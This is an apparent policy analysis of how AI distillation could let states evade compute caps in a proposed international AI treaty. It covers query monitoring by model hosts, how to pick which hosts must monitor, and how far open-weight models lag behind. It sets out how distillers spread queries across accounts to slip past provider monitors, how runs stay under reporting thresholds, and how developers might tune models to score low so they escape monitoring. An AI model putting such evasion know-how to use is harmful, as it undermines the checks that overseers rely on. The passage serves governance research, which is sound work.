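# Gaps in treaty monitoring of AI distillation when some model providers stay outside

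## Why a limit on AI training would also need to watch model queries

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would cap the computing anyone may use to train an AI model. As in arms control, states that fear the same technology would accept a limit and check on one another. States that join are parties, and the rest are non-parties. No such treaty is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) placed the international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) was still based on an assumption about who would sign, namely the NATO members and China, with some less capable states left outside.

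The drafts control training by controlling chips, but a state barred from running a huge training job can get around this by querying a model that someone else has already trained and training its own model on the answers. There may be little unusual to see in the state's data centres, so the provider of the queried model is better placed to notice.

### How the training limit works

One complete draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

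The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance, so the draft uses that number as a proxy for ability.

| What the draft measures | Line | Consequence above the line |
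|---|---|---|
| A new training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| A set of connected or co-located AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of chip memory | Move to a declared, monitored facility |

Post-training is any training after a model's first, broad round of learning. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

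Parties would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than sixteen chips and bring it into a declared facility. A technical body would track new chips from the factory to those facilities, which looks feasible because so few companies make the chips or the machines used to manufacture them. At the facilities, inspectors would use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared jobs to tell whether the chips were being used to train a model or only to run one for users. A training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, who could see the code and training data first.

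The chip threshold is roughly consistent with the FLOP thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban on new training. The owner of a cluster that size would therefore be unlikely to reach that threshold, but could reach the one for the post-training ban, 10^23 FLOP, in about ten weeks.

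### How distillation gets round it

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In the classic form, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which carry more information than the top answer alone. The usual procedure for language models is simpler, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes it in three steps. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher generate a response to each, and trains the student on the pairs, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) until it is likely to produce responses like the teacher's. Responses that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student also learns how to break a problem down.

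Distillation requires only a few things. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, assumes an attacker with access to the teacher, a base model to serve as the student, and enough computing power to fine-tune the student. A chip treaty covers only the computing power, and only above a certain threshold.

Suppose a developer collects a million teacher answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) and trains a student with 32 billion parameters on them once. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the run would use 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^9), or about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly a twenty-fifth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, and sixteen H100s would finish in under seven hours. The same student could be trained on some 50 billion tokens of teacher output before its developer had to report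 it. A million answers will not make a mid-sized model equal to a frontier one, but they may well be enough to pass on a particular skill.

Training the teacher model takes a large amount of computing, but none of it counts towards the student's total. Someone else did that training, perhaps years earlier or in a country outside the treaty. The draft also leaves out the computing the teacher uses to generate its answers, because it defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters.

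Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, raised the same problem for domestic law. They note that the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data towards a model's computing total, but that neither the Act nor the since-revoked US executive order on AI dealt with the reuse of one model to build another. They estimate that such reuse could reduce the computing needed by a factor of up to about ten. If that held, a student trained right at the MIRI draft's 10^24 limit could match a model trained at 10^25.

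The tenfold figure is uncertain because it relies on small students of models that are now several generations old, and partly on the size of those students rather than the computing used to train them. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best students needed 60% less computing than ordinary models of equal performance, only a 2.5-fold reduction. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure this.

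In one of their scenarios, a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller student model that falls below the threshold. They write that this evades regulation only if regulators fail to check unreleased models. Chip inspections in countries that have joined the treaty should expose such a teacher during training, but they would not expose one that predates the treaty or that a non-party trained on its own territory.

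Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either regulating every student model whose teacher model was over the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Either rule would work only if the regulator knew that distillation had taken place.

### Whether the available teachers are worth copying

A sceptic could object that a student model seldom gets far beyond its teacher, so distillation only spreads abilities that somebody already has. This objection has some force against the MIRI draft, which would let people go on using existing models. Barnett (2026), restating the same regime in *The Closing Window*, says those models can stay in use because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If every available teacher is harmless, copying one does limited damage.

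The objection fails once there is a teacher model stronger than any the treaty would let a party build. Such models could come from non-parties that continue training, or they could predate the treaty. The later states sign, the stronger the pre-treaty models will be. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025.

Many of those are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using these models, and rely on the post-training limit to prevent large modifications. But a developer who uses an old model as a teacher does not modify it, so the post-training limit does not apply to the teacher. A student built from scratch falls under the looser limit for new models.

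### What the verification proposals contain

Published plans for verifying an AI treaty barely cover any of this. The MIRI draft doesn't mention distillation in its articles or the notes to them. A rule could be added to the draft's list of approved training techniques, which could cover data generation methods. But the list applies only to training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and the student model in the invented case uses far less.

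*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals policy by policy. Its tables have no row for distillation or for monitoring queries to models. The closest entries are identity checks on customers who rent computing power, which two of the eight proposals include, and limits on cloud access for non-parties, which only the MIRI draft includes. The paper covers only hardware controls, so its tables would not show a passing mention of distillation in one of the proposals.

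Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Four of them are ways training thresholds could erode: distributed training, better algorithms, new paradigms and failed research bans. Distillation would fit in that group but is missing from it. A working paper from the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a small training run for a student model falls outside its scope by design.

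Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own reports of how much computing power they use, and that none has set up an independent technical check on whether a developer used distillation to stay under a threshold. But Ansari is discussing domestic rules and does not propose monitoring queries.

### What query monitoring looks at

Query monitoring means checking the requests sent to a model for signs that someone is collecting its answers to train another model. The host has to do this because it sees the requests. A host is anyone who runs a model and answers queries to it, whether or not they built it. A provider is a company that gives others paid or free access to a model it hosts.

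Providers already monitor queries for their own reasons. In 2026, Anthropic and Google, which both have a commercial interest in the matter, reported large distillation campaigns against their models. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes the evidence providers can use. The oldest method flags single accounts whose queries look unusual. Distillers respond by spreading their queries over many accounts, so that each looks like an ordinary customer. Providers then try to link the accounts through network, payment and device data.

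If a careful distiller has removed those traces, the monitor has only the questions to examine. Software can turn each question into a set of numbers that represents its topic. The monitor then looks for groups of accounts whose questions favor the same topics more strongly than those from groups of ordinary users did in earlier weeks.

The evidence of distillation is in the pattern across thousands of requests, which may all be harmless school mathematics. Many AI companies also monitor for people seeking help with biological weapons, but in that case a single request can be incriminating.

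A treaty would also change why a provider monitors queries. The provider in *DistillGuard* wants to degrade any student model that learns from its outputs while keeping the service good for everyone else. A provider that does not mind being copied, or that charges for it, has no such motive, so the treaty would have to give it a reason to monitor.

### Sensitivity and coverage

Whether query monitoring would catch a state that distils depends on two separate factors, sensitivity and coverage. Sensitivity is how often a monitor catches distillation at a host that takes part, and coverage is which hosts take part. Khilar tested the sensitivity of monitors on real chat records and found that, working from queries alone, they caught crude campaigns in most weeks but missed well-disguised ones.

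Each host has some chance *s* of noticing a distillation campaign, with *s* = 0 for a host that does not monitor. A state that wants to evade a treaty can choose the host with the lowest *s* among those whose models are good enough teachers for its purpose. Its risk of detection is therefore the minimum *s* among those hosts. The average across all hosts would describe the risk only if distillers picked hosts at random. A single adequate teacher at an unmonitored host outside the treaty brings the minimum to zero, however good the monitoring is elsewhere.

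Research on detection has had little reason to study customers who switch providers. Khilar and *DistillGuard* both consider one provider protecting one model. That is enough for a company, which does not need to worry about a customer who leaves to copy a competitor's model, but such customers are the main problem for a treaty.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that monitoring all copies of a deployed model would be difficult because inspectors would have to know of every copy in use. Their most promising solution was to secure a model's weights so well that they never leave one data centre, and to monitor that data centre closely. This could work for a model whose owner keeps the weights secure, but it cannot work for one that is already free to download because, according to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or even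 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

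## Which model hosts would have to take part

A monitoring scheme has to start with a list of possible teacher models, because a distiller needs only one good teacher that nobody monitors. The list must name hosts as well as models, since a popular model may be sold by its developer, several cloud companies and many resellers, each of which can supply the same answers.

### Who sees the query and who knows the customer

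| Kind of host | Who can read the queries | Who knows the customer | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API or chat subscription | The developer | The developer | The developer's home state, plus privacy law where the customer lives |
| Cloud platform that resells the model | The cloud company, and usually not the developer | The cloud company | The cloud company's home state and the state where the data centre stands |
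| Aggregator that passes requests on | The aggregator and the host behind it | Only the aggregator | The aggregator's home state for the account, the host's for the model |
| Company hosting an open-weight model | That company | That company | Its home state and the state where its chips are |
| A state's own laboratory | The state | The state | The state's own, often including secrecy law |

The developer's own service is the easiest case. The developer has a record of each chat subscriber's account, payment method and device. It knows less about who is using its API (the interface through which a customer's software sends queries), because the customer is often a business with thousands of users of its own. Some business contracts also require the developer to delete queries immediately. This would be a problem for the kind of monitor Khilar tested, which compares this week's queries with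 those from earlier weeks. A treaty would therefore have to override such contracts or have the monitor run before deletion.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell other companies' models through their clouds. Typically the cloud company runs the model on its own machines and promises customers that the developer will not see their data. A developer could monitor its own API perfectly and still miss a distillation campaign run through a cloud, so the duty to monitor has to fall on the cloud company too.

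Aggregators are harder to monitor. They sell one account that works with many companies' models and forward each request to the host of the chosen model. The host can read the request, but it arrives under the aggregator's name, mixed with other customers' requests, and the payment and network traces lead only to the aggregator. Resellers of model access were already involved in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026. Either the aggregator would have to do the monitoring, or it would have to attach a stable customer number to every request so that the host could.

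Others can host an open-weight model without involving its developer, who has no way of seeing who has done it. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model, includes the few commands needed to install free software and start answering queries, so anyone with the chips can become a host in about a day. People can host smaller models for their own use without special chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio that run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see them.

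A government that owns an AI laboratory also owns the teacher model it might want to distil. Query monitoring at such a laboratory relies on the state to report on itself, so it is worth little without inspection. The laboratory may also be missing from public rankings because it has never released a model. The same is true of a company that keeps its best model for its own staff.

Several states could claim jurisdiction over a single query. For example, an American company's model might run in a Japanese data centre and answer a customer of an aggregator in Singapore. A treaty that binds hosts only by nationality would miss foreign companies operating on a party's soil, and one that binds them only by location would let a party's companies escape it by moving their machines abroad. Binding a host on either ground closes both gaps, but a non-party's company with its chips in a non-party state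 would remain uncovered.

### Setting the line by training compute

No government will require every hobbyist with a small model to keep query logs, so the treaty needs a capability threshold above which a model's host must monitor queries. The natural threshold is the ability of the best model the treaty still allows a party to train, because distilling from a weaker model would help an evader little. This threshold is difficult to apply because ability is hard to measure.

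Training compute is the measure regulators know best. Gomes explains that under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and that the European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers know in advance how much compute they will use, and they cannot lower that figure by having the model do badly on a test.

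Outsiders can only estimate how much compute a model's training used. For example, Maier (2026) writes in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Mistral trained Mistral Large 4, a French model from October 2026, on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), puts the duration at about two months. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at peak. If the chips ran at a third of that rate for sixty days, the total was about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Mistral over a 10^25 threshold. If they ran at a fifth, the total was just under 10^25, and France would not be on the list of hosts that have to take part.

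Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban new training, would clearly include Mistral but also many other models. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above that level in mid-2025, though some of them are now poor teachers for distillation.

A more serious flaw in selecting hosts by compute is that it leaves out the host of a student distilled with little compute, however capable the student is, and that student can then be used to train others. The rules for students that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest would cover that host, but only if the regulator knows about the distillation.

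### Setting it by a benchmark index

The Intelligence Index, a benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), measures ability directly and covers most of the leading models. Version 5, released on 27 October, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted areas: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

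A model's score depends on which version of the index is used. On 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given Kimi 55 points, two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, on version 5 of the index, Kimi had 46 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. A treaty with a threshold of 50 points would have covered Kimi's developer, Moonshot, on the first date but not the second, though the model was the same.

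Tying the threshold to a reference model instead of a number would not have helped, since Kimi went from two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to eleven behind when the weights and tests changed. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of models, records the date of every score for this reason. Freezing one version would not work for long either, because the strongest models eventually get nearly everything right and the questions leak into training data. A treaty body would probably have to own its tests, revise them, and keep a host on the list once it had qualified.

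The score also depends on how long the host lets the model work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost per task. A host could offer only the lowest setting and argue that its service falls below a threshold of 40. That might be a fair argument for a closed model if somebody checks the setting, but it doesn't hold for an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the model chooses the setting.

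South Korea's government used the index in 2026 to help choose which national AI projects to keep funding, so the teams wanted high scores. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) quotes an industry source who worried about models tuned to the test. Under a treaty, developers would instead have a reason to seek low scores, because a low score would spare the host from monitoring. It is also easier for a developer to make a model underperform than to make one excel.

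### Setting it by dangerous skills

An average score can hide the ability a distiller wants. A model that scores 20 on tests carrying 90% of an index's weight and 80 on a test carrying the other 10% has an index score of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26. It looks mediocre, but it would be an excellent teacher for a developer who wanted that one skill. A skill that the index leaves out adds nothing to the score, and version 5 has no test devoted to cybersecurity or biology.

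Real models are uneven in this way. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, Kimi had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but was 12 points behind the leader overall. Six models led at least one of the nine tests.

Mistral Large 4 is a more worrying case. It scored 38 on the previous version of the index, ranking 64th of 225 models. But 商傳媒 also reports that it scored 82% on the CyberGym-E2E-AA cybersecurity test and 50 on Artificial Analysis's separate Cyber Index, level with the Chinese GLM-5.3-Flash. In *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) likewise names a cyber test as the model's best result. A treaty mainly concerned with cyberattacks would have reason to include Mistral, but a general threshold of 30 would exclude it.

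Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, has a similar profile in programming. In tests by Amazon (2026), it solved 74% of tasks in the DeepSWE software benchmark, compared with 71% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On scientific research tasks, it scored 21%, compared with 68% for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon had an incentive to publish flattering comparisons, but a model can be worth copying for its programming ability even if it doesn't beat Opus.

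The alternative is to test for the particular skills the treaty's drafters fear and to require monitoring from the host of any model that passes in even one of them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that illustrates the format, with 206 tasks in eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and the use of AI to improve AI. Its designers chose fields for their commercial value rather than their danger, so a treaty would need different tasks. Its ranking also differs from that of the general index, with GPT-6.2 Astra first instead of Claude Fable 5.2.

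Tests of this kind bring in specialised models that an index misses, and they drop general-purpose models with no dangerous skill. They are also awkward to run, because the questions about biological weapons have to stay secret and a model trained to refuse them will look harmless. Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model. Gomes cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Testers would therefore have to measure open-weight models with their refusals removed. Distilling a closed model that reliably refuses is a less effective way to transfer the forbidden skill, but it may still transfer the general reasoning behind it.

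None of the three measures is good enough alone. Compute could serve as a simple first filter. Every model above some modest compute threshold would go to the testers, and the results of the skill tests could then determine which hosts have to monitor. Students of strong teachers would need to be tested whatever their compute. The general index would be most useful for catching models missed by the other two measures.

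### The possible teachers in late 2026

The table lists one model from each of nine developers to show the range of countries and of open and closed weights, so it is not a full ranking. The scores are from version 5 of the Intelligence Index or its minor update, 5.0.1. Where the effort setting is known, it is high or maximum. The three companies at the top have other closed models that score well above any model from China. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra score between 57 and 59, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 50.

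| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | Closed | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | United States | Closed | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States | Closed | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | Open | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Open | 32 |
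| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | Open | 25 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | Open | 25 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | Open | No score |

Fable's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. We calculated GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62 from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra's 57. Google's best score may now be higher than 60, because it has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan and colleagues call an impressive improvement. Kimi's score of 46 dates from before Moonshot published the model's weights, which were out by 5 November according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October.

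The scores of 25 are the least reliable. They come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a French summary written by software and published without anyone reading it. Its 13-point drop for Mistral is consistent with the 12 to 16 points that, according to the same summary, twelve models with published or promised weights lost in the move to version 5.

Ergo's scores on individual tests in the index give a rough idea of where it would rank. It scored 70% on AutomationBench-AA, between GLM-5.3 (62%) and Kimi (73%), and its 21% in science also falls between their scores. These results would be consistent with an index score somewhere in the thirties or low forties.

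South Korea is the hardest country to place. In August, 서 reported that on version 4.1.1 of the index, Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, scored 47, Upstage's Solar Open2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. If Motif 3's score has since fallen as much as those of the twelve other models, it would now be in the low thirties, close to DeepSeek's. But Downing reported in October that Mistral Large 4 ranked best in independent tests among models from outside the United States and China, which would put every Korean model at or below Mistral's level. Downing's ranking is the better guide because the index had changed since August.

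Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the government dropped Motif from its national project that same month despite the benchmark result. A treaty inventory copied from Seoul's list of national champions would have left out the model with the highest score.

There is less evidence about other countries. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) credits the United Arab Emirates with top-tier models and names Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, without giving index scores. Cohere designs its systems for customers to run privately, so in Canada's case many of the hosts would be banks and government offices. Japan, India and Russia also have companies that train their own models. Downing's ranking suggests that none of these countries was ahead of France in October, but it does not cover individual skills,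 so an accurate inventory would require testing their models one by one.

### How many states that makes

| Line on index version 5 | States with a developer at or above it | What the lower line adds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 (United States) | |
| 40 | 2 (United States, China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 25 | 3 (United States, China, France) | Mistral Large 4, and many more American and Chinese models |

A threshold of 30 would still involve only two states, but more companies in each. Below 25, the number of states would probably rise quickly, with South Korea among the first to join. A separate threshold for cybersecurity could bring in France even if the general threshold stayed at 50.

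These figures count only the states where developers are based, so they understate how many states would have to take part once a model's weights are open. Every known model above 50 is closed, and American law reaches the companies that own those models and the American clouds that resell them, including their data centres abroad. Lowering the threshold to 40 adds one developer, but it also adds every place where someone could run Kimi, whose weights are open. Gomes cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics chips that AI models run on. The number of states that could host Kimi may be somewhat higher or lower than 30, because the survey left out private and military data centres and some of the 30 may lack chips suited to so large a model.

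Parties could at least find the hosts on their own territory. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 GB at one byte each, the memory of thirty-five H100 chips. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 GB, and the MIRI draft would require a cluster to move into a declared facility at 1,280 GB. A host in a party state would therefore already be on the inspectors' register, unless it ran the model very slowly from ordinary memory. But Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each fit on seven H100s, few enough for its host to stay off the register.

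## How to measure the gap left by a missing host

The gap left by an unmonitored host depends far more on the quality of its model than on its size, because a distiller needs very little traffic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the text needed to distil the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models at around 4 billion tokens. A host too small to appear in any market-share table could supply that much. The easiest measure of coverage to report is the share of the world's queries that pass through monitored hosts, since providers can count queries. But that share will usually be high because a few large companies serve most users, even if an unmonitored host offers a model worth distilling.

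### The protected margin

For a skill *k*, such as finding software vulnerabilities, let *c*(*h*, *k*) be the score of the model at host *h*. Then:

- *T*(*k*) is the highest *c*(*h*, *k*) among all hosts, which is the ability of the best teacher anywhere.
- *U*(*k*) is the highest *c*(*h*, *k*) among hosts that no participant monitors, which is the ability of the best uncovered teacher.
- *M*(*k*) = *T*(*k*) − *U*(*k*) is the protected margin.

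If nobody monitors the best teacher, *T* and *U* are equal and the margin is zero. An open-weight model counts as uncovered from the day its developer publishes the weights.

Here is an invented example with five hosts, two of which stay outside the treaty.

| Host | Score | Share of all queries | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 45% | Yes |
| B | 97 | 30% | Yes |
| C | 95 | 20% | Yes |
| D | 90 | 2% | No |
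| E | 84 | 3% | No |

Monitoring covers 95% of queries, but a state can still distil from D, so the margin is only 100 − 90 = 10 points.

If E joins, the monitored share of queries rises to 98%, but the margin stays at 10 because distillers had no reason to use E while D was available. If D joins instead, the share rises only to 97%, but the best uncovered score falls to 84 and the margin grows to 16. Officials who tried to maximise the monitored share would therefore recruit E when they should recruit D.

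The same subtraction shows how losing a host would affect the margin. With D and E still outside, losing C would cut the margin from 10 to 5, losing B would cut it to 3, and losing A would eliminate it.

The margin doesn't show whether the uncovered teacher is already dangerous. If a model needs a score of 80 to plan a serious cyberattack, then D and E are both good enough teachers, and raising the margin from 10 to 16 achieves little. Monitoring protects only the abilities between *U* and *T* from distillation, so a treaty body would have to publish *U* as well as the margin and compare *U* with the score it considers dangerous.

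### Margins on real tests

The margin can differ greatly between skills. The table below uses results that Artificial Analysis published in October 2026 with version 5 of its index. It assumes that every closed model is monitored and no open-weight model is.

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | 68% | 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 63% | 34% | 29 |
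| CritPt v2 (hard physics problems) | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 46% | 28% | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Below 67% | 67% | 0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on every test except FrontierCode, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads. Kimi outscored the closed models on command-line work, so monitoring them would have protected nothing in that area. Stronger closed models have since come out, and some of the margins between closed and open-weight models have probably grown.

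If Moonshot had been monitoring its own service before it published Kimi's weights, the best uncovered teacher for scientific research tasks would have been DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 13%, and the margin would have been 50 points. Publishing the weights would then have cut the margin to 29 points, even with the same treaty signatories.

### From points to months

The gap is easier to interpret in months than in points, because points on different tests are not comparable and few policymakers would know what to make of a ten-point margin. The lag is usually measured as the time since any model first reached the uncovered teacher's score. In the invented example, if the best model passed 90 points five months ago and 84 points eight months ago, recruiting D lengthens the lag from five months to eight.

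Dividing the margin by the frontier's rate of progress should give a similar answer, but that rate varies. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Progress then sped up. The best model in Epoch's spring data scored 159, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, the frontier would gain 8 points in under four months.

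A lag in months also doesn't show how far the uncovered teacher trails the best model in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 51 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had since reached 60.

The forward-looking question matters more for a treaty. If parties stop training stronger models, *T* stops rising, and the delay gained from monitoring is the time the uncovered developer needs to close the margin, which depends on its own speed. In the example, if D's owner gains one point a month, it will take ten months to reach A, although A's score was at D's level only five months ago. An owner that can no longer get advanced chips might take much longer. The backward-looking lag is still a useful starting estimate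 because it is the only one anyone can measure today.

### How far behind the uncovered teachers are now

There are no non-parties yet to measure, so the closest evidence comes from comparing open-weight or Chinese models with the best closed American ones. The open-weight and Chinese groups overlap heavily because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which evaluates individual models, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the gap in hacking skills in *How Far Behind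 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry, for Epoch, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) gives the newest general figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time.

| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
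| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best on each day | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's own published results would put V4 Pro about two months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, in which the company concedes a gap of three to six months. CAISI's estimate of eight months came from tests that included some with unpublished questions. V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in a public mathematics contest, and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On CAISI's private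 test of moving software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI belongs to a government that accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so one can reasonably ask whether it picked unflattering tests. It says it committed to the tests before seeing results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Other evidence points to private tests as the cause. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private data but 4 to 6 months on public ones. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, which has a larger share of private tests, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi grew from 3 points to 12, though other changes to the tests may explain part of the increase.

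This is probably because developers of open-weight models tune them harder to public tests, which Epoch gives as one reason its own four-month figure may be too low.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch re-estimated all the scores many times from random samples of its data, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors the open-weight model. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

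Raschka's figure depends heavily on the day of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the same scale, was 177 days behind.

At least one estimate comes from an organization that campaigns for open models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, using data on how long a task a model can complete. That is close to Epoch's result.

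Extrapolating any trend in these numbers would be unwise. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not believe this result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of three months. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a leading company finds a new method and pulls ahead, then others work out the method and close the gap. The gap could be much smaller at the end of such a cycle than at the start, so a treaty body would need to measure it again after every major release.

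For a treaty concerned with cyberattacks, Barry's six to seven months is probably the best current estimate, because it is recent and specific to that skill. AISI's range of four to seven months is based on an older model, and the seven-month figure comes from a small set of simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks.

### Whether students fall short of their teachers

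The protected margin uses a teacher model's ability as a proxy for its student's future ability. The clearest public test of that assumption is DeepSeek-R1, which its developer distilled into several smaller models from the Chinese Qwen family. Epoch AI compares R1's scores with those of its students.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | General maths (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
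| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

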